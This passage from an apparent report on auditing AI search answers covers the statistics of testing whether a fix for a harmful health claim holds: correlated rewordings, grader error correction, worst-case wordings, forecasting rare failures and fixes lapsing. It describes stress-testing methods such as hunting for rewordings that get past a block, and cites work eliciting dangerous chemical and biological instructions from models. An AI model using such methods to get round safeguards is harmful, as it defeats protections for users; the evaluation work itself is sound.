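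Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. A tester needs 458 searches for a clean result to be ten times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Much rarer failures require an impractical number of searches, and Kaur argues that testers then have to rely on other kinds of evidence.

An operator can get stronger evidence by choosing searches that would almost certainly fail if the fix hadn't worked. Suppose a search has a 90% chance of returning the claim if its cause remains and a 10% chance if the cause has gone. A single clean run is then nine times as likely after a successful repair as after a failed one. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 clean random searches to favor a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over one of 1 in 1,000 as strongly. The operator could therefore start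 by testing, with any block lifted, the wordings that failed most often before the repair. But this tests only the cause behind those wordings, and other wordings may return the claim for a different reason.

### Rewordings that resemble each other

Twenty searches made from one template, such as "normal liver range for a woman of 70" with different ages, are not 20 independent draws, because the system will probably treat them alike. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

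design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of searches from each template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of searches by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent searches.

In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The 20 answers to each prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9, and the 2,400 answers were worth only as much as 407 independent ones.

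Suppose a tester runs 300 liver searches, 20 from each of 15 templates, and all are clean. With the same correlation, they count as about 51 independent searches, and the upper bound is 5.7% instead of the 1% it would be if all 300 were independent. If the searches in each template always pass or fail together, the 300 searches count as only 15, and the bound is 18%.

If every result is clean, the tester can't estimate ρ from them because they don't vary. The tester has to estimate it from the answers before the fix instead. That estimate may be too low if, for example, a block lets through every search that uses an abbreviation and stops all the others.

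Translations have a similar effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a test of 250 maths questions, each written in ten languages. The margin of error was 1.9 times as wide as it would have been for 2,500 unrelated questions.

Very similar wordings are still worth testing on AI Overviews. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) tested tiny changes to 200 searches, such as writing "what's" for "what is" or adding a question mark. The sources cited before and after the change had a similarity of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for two runs of an unchanged search. Switching from a computer to a phone also changed the sources, so a tester should try both.

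### More wordings or more repeats

Repeating a search helps with a different problem, because the same wording can return different answers. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes a test with questions whose answers could be classified as yes, no or mixed. When researchers repeated the questions after five minutes or a day, the AI Overview's verdict had changed for 11% to 17% of them. For example, the answer to whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre changed from no to yes after five minutes.

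If a wording returns the harmful claim in 10% of runs, a test of five runs will miss it 59% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the claim at least once.

However, new wordings soon become more useful than further repeats for estimating the average failure rate. Miller gives an example in which questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it six times reduces the variance by five ninths. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

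The choice matters for AI search too. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from Germany and the United States. The prompts asked for lists, and two answers to the same prompt had different first items 32% of the time. Differences between prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variation in answer stability. A prompt's topic, language and other recorded features explained only about a fifth of those differences, so a tester can't easily guess which wordings will get unstable answers. Prompts the researchers wrote themselves got more stable answers than prompts from existing collections, which is a reason to prefer real searches in a test.

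Miller advises against switching off the model's randomness when testing an internal copy, even though this would make results easier to reproduce. A wording that returns the harmful claim in 30% of ordinary runs might never return it with the randomness off, and the tester would wrongly pass it.

### Common and rare wordings

The average failure rate depends on how often people type each wording. If wording i accounts for a share wᵢ of all searches in scope and fails at a rate rᵢ, the average is:

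r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

If one of 50 rewordings always fails and the others never do, counting them equally gives a failure rate of 2%. The true rate depends on how often people type the failing wording. It is 20% if that wording is "lft results" and accounts for a fifth of searches, but 0.01% if it is a misspelling that one person in 10,000 types.

How searches are weighted may affect one measurement but not another. In the spring 2026 audit by Xu and colleagues, some searches appeared many times because they kept trending. Giving every distinct search equal weight raised the share of searches with an AI Overview from 13.7% to 16.0%, but barely changed the share of claims that the cited pages supported, from 89.0% to 89.1%.

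An operator can draw searches at random from its logs, so that common wordings appear in the right proportion. Testing the most common wordings separately is often more efficient. If ten wordings account for 70% of searches, the operator can run each of them hundreds of times and draw a random sample from the remaining 30%. If that sample contains 59 searches, all without the error, the failure rate for the remaining 30% is at most 5%, which adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the overall average. Sampling all searches together would take about 200 searches without an error to reach the same 1.5-point limit.

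### Mistakes by the grader

A large test needs an automatic grader, usually a language model, and it will make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The share it flags, p, therefore includes correctly flagged harmful answers and false alarms:

p = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models:

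r = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives realistic values for a grader's accuracy, though on a different task. When GPT-5.4 looked for similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers, it identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (sensitivity 0.871) and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others (specificity 0.968). If a grader with these values flagged 50 of 1,000 search answers, the corrected failure rate would be 0.018 / 0.839, or 2.1%, and more than half of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

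That estimate is unstable because it depends on three mistakes among 94 pairs. With two mistakes the corrected rate would be 3.4%, and with four it would be 0.9%. The researchers allowed for this by recalculating their results 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for the grader's accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes even less stable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

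When failures are rare, it is simpler for people to read every flagged answer and discard the false alarms, but they still need to know how many harmful answers the grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic grader that reported no failures in a batch from a commercial AI agent, although its measured sensitivity was only about 0.2. The paper concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some answers.

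Once people have measured the grader's sensitivity, the tester can divide the zero-failure bound by it. After 299 searches with nothing flagged, the bound is about 1.15% if the sensitivity is 0.871, but 5% if it is 0.2. Harmful answers saved before the fix are useful for measuring sensitivity because there are plenty of them. But the failures that remain after the fix may be subtler, such as an answer with a vague warning, so people should also read a sample of the answers the grader passed.

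### Average rate, worst wording and repeated attempts

Even when the average failure rate across rewordings is low, one wording can return the harmful claim every time. A low average can also be too high for people who reword their question several times, since each attempt is another chance to get the claim. An operator therefore needs to decide whether to limit the average rate, the rate for the worst wording, or the chance of getting the claim at least once in several attempts.

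Suppose there are 200 equally common wordings. With fix A, each of them returns the harmful claim in 2% of runs. With fix B, one wording always returns it and the other 199 never do. The operator has set three limits:

| Target | Limit | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all searches | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Worst wording | 20% | 2% | 100% |
| At least one harmful answer in five different wordings | 5% | 9.6% | 2.5% |

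Fix A meets the limits for the average and the worst wording but fails the limit for repeated attempts (1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%). Fix B fails only on its worst wording, and a tester who tried 59 of the 200 wordings at random would miss that wording about 70% of the time. The zero-failure bound applies only to the average, so it doesn't rule out a single bad wording. A tester has to look for one deliberately among abbreviations, misspellings and other searches that the fix might not cover.

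The average is the right measure for estimating how many harmful answers people see in a day. The worst wording matters because the same patients may keep using it, for instance if it is the abbreviation on their printout. Repeated attempts matter because Google advises people to try several versions of a question.

The 9.6% assumes that the five attempts are independent. In practice, failures cluster, as they did when Yu and colleagues reworded questions for Llama-3.1-8B. Clustering means fewer people see the harmful claim, but it makes the claim more convincing to those who do. A patient who tries "lft range", "lft normal range" and "lft levels" may get the same wrong answer three times and take this as confirmation.

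### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test of 1,000 rewordings can't include the worst wording among 100,000, but it may contain hints of how bad that wording will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method to estimate this, mainly at the AI company Anthropic. They rely on the fact that a query which seems safe may still produce a harmful answer once in a few hundred runs. For rewordings, the method would work as follows:

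1. Run each rewording many times and record p, the share of runs that return the harmful claim.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of rewordings that score at least ψ.
4. To forecast the worst of n rewordings, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back into a probability.

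In a hypothetical example, the worst 1 in 100 rewordings return the claim in at least 1% of runs, and the worst 1 in 1,000 in at least 10%. These rates are 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, so the exponent has halved. On a straight line, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of rewordings. The forecast is 10^(−0.5), or about 32%, for the worst of 10,000 rewordings and about 56% for the worst of 100,000.

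Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to make Claude models explain how to produce dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest probability of a particular harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a search operator, since the true value behind a forecast of 3% could be anywhere from 0.3% to 30%.

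These experiments mostly used probabilities taken directly from the model. A search answer can express the harmful claim in many ways, so the operator can't use that method and would have to run each rewording repeatedly. Running 1,000 rewordings a hundred times each produces 100,000 answers to grade. In a smaller experiment with repeated runs, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time. They suggest saving effort by stopping early on questions unlikely to be among the worst.

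The forecast also depends heavily on ten results and assumes that later searches will resemble those in the test. It probably works better for a repair, after which the model sometimes leaves out the warning, than for a block. A wording usually either gets past a block or doesn't, so there may be no gradual rise in probability from which to forecast the worst case.

### Why a fix can lapse

A fix that passes every test can stop working when another part of the system changes. A new language model won't contain edits the operator made to the old one, and it may follow instructions differently. A new encoder gives searches different similarity scores, so a threshold that used to block "lft reference range" may let it through. A new web page can repeat the harmful claim, as the news article about glue on pizza did. If Google starts showing overviews for more searches, some of the new overviews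 may be for wordings the fix never covered.

Repeated measurements show that AI search answers change from day to day, but much of that change is chance. For *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) sent Swiss-German consumer questions to four AI search services, including Google's AI Mode, for about 45 days. The sources cited on consecutive days had an average Jaccard score of 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the subject. Runs within 24 hours of each other had practically the same scores, 0.32 to 0.43.

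The cited sources do change over longer periods. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected daily answers to 651 questions about home internet in the United States for 90 days. They measured how much of the variation in citations between pages of the same website persisted from one two-week period to another. For ChatGPT, 40% persisted after two weeks and 14% after ten. The figures were 47% and 29% for Gemini, and 22% and 0% for Perplexity. The engines write new searches for every answer, which helps explain why the cited pages keep changing.

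AI Overviews seem to change in the same way. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, the links in overviews collected about two months apart overlapped by only 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary search results. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, two simultaneous runs overlapped by 66%. The two studies used different searches, so the gap between 18% and 66% is only a rough measure of change over time. The range of topics in the answers stayed largely stable over the two months, so a harmful claim could persist while its sources change.

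An overview's text changes much more often than whether one appears. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of results for the same search on different days. In 95.9% of pairs, an overview appeared both times or neither time. When one appeared both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of pairs.

None of these studies tracked a harmful claim after a fix, so they show that the conditions for a lapse are common but not how often fixes lapse.

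### When to test again

The operator should repeat the test whenever it changes something the fix depends on:

- **A new model, encoder or set of instructions:** run the whole test, including neighbouring questions, before releasing the change.
- **A new activation rule:** run the whole test and add wordings that had no AI answer before.
- **A change to the ranking, or a new page that contains the claim:** run all the rewordings and save the pages that the system retrieves.
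- **No known change:** run a few searches every day and the whole test at least every ten weeks, by which time most of the pattern in Chen and Koudas's citations had changed.

A small daily check finds a complete lapse sooner than a large weekly one. Suppose the operator runs ten independent searches a day. If the fix stops working and half of all searches return the claim, the first day's check will almost certainly reveal it. If only 5% do, the chance of detecting the claim is 40% on the first day and 95% within six days. If the operator instead ran all of the week's seventy searches on one day, a complete lapse could go unnoticed for almost seven days.

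Daily checks also produce more false alarms. A grader with a specificity of 0.968 that checks ten harmless answers a day would wrongly flag at least one of them on 28% of days. A person should therefore read each flagged answer and rerun the search before anyone blocks or changes anything.

Outsiders seldom know when Google changes its model or its rules. A charity could keep a fixed list of rewordings and record each week how many produce an overview. That number is normally stable, so a sudden jump would be a good reason to repeat the full test, particularly if overviews return for searches where Google had removed them.
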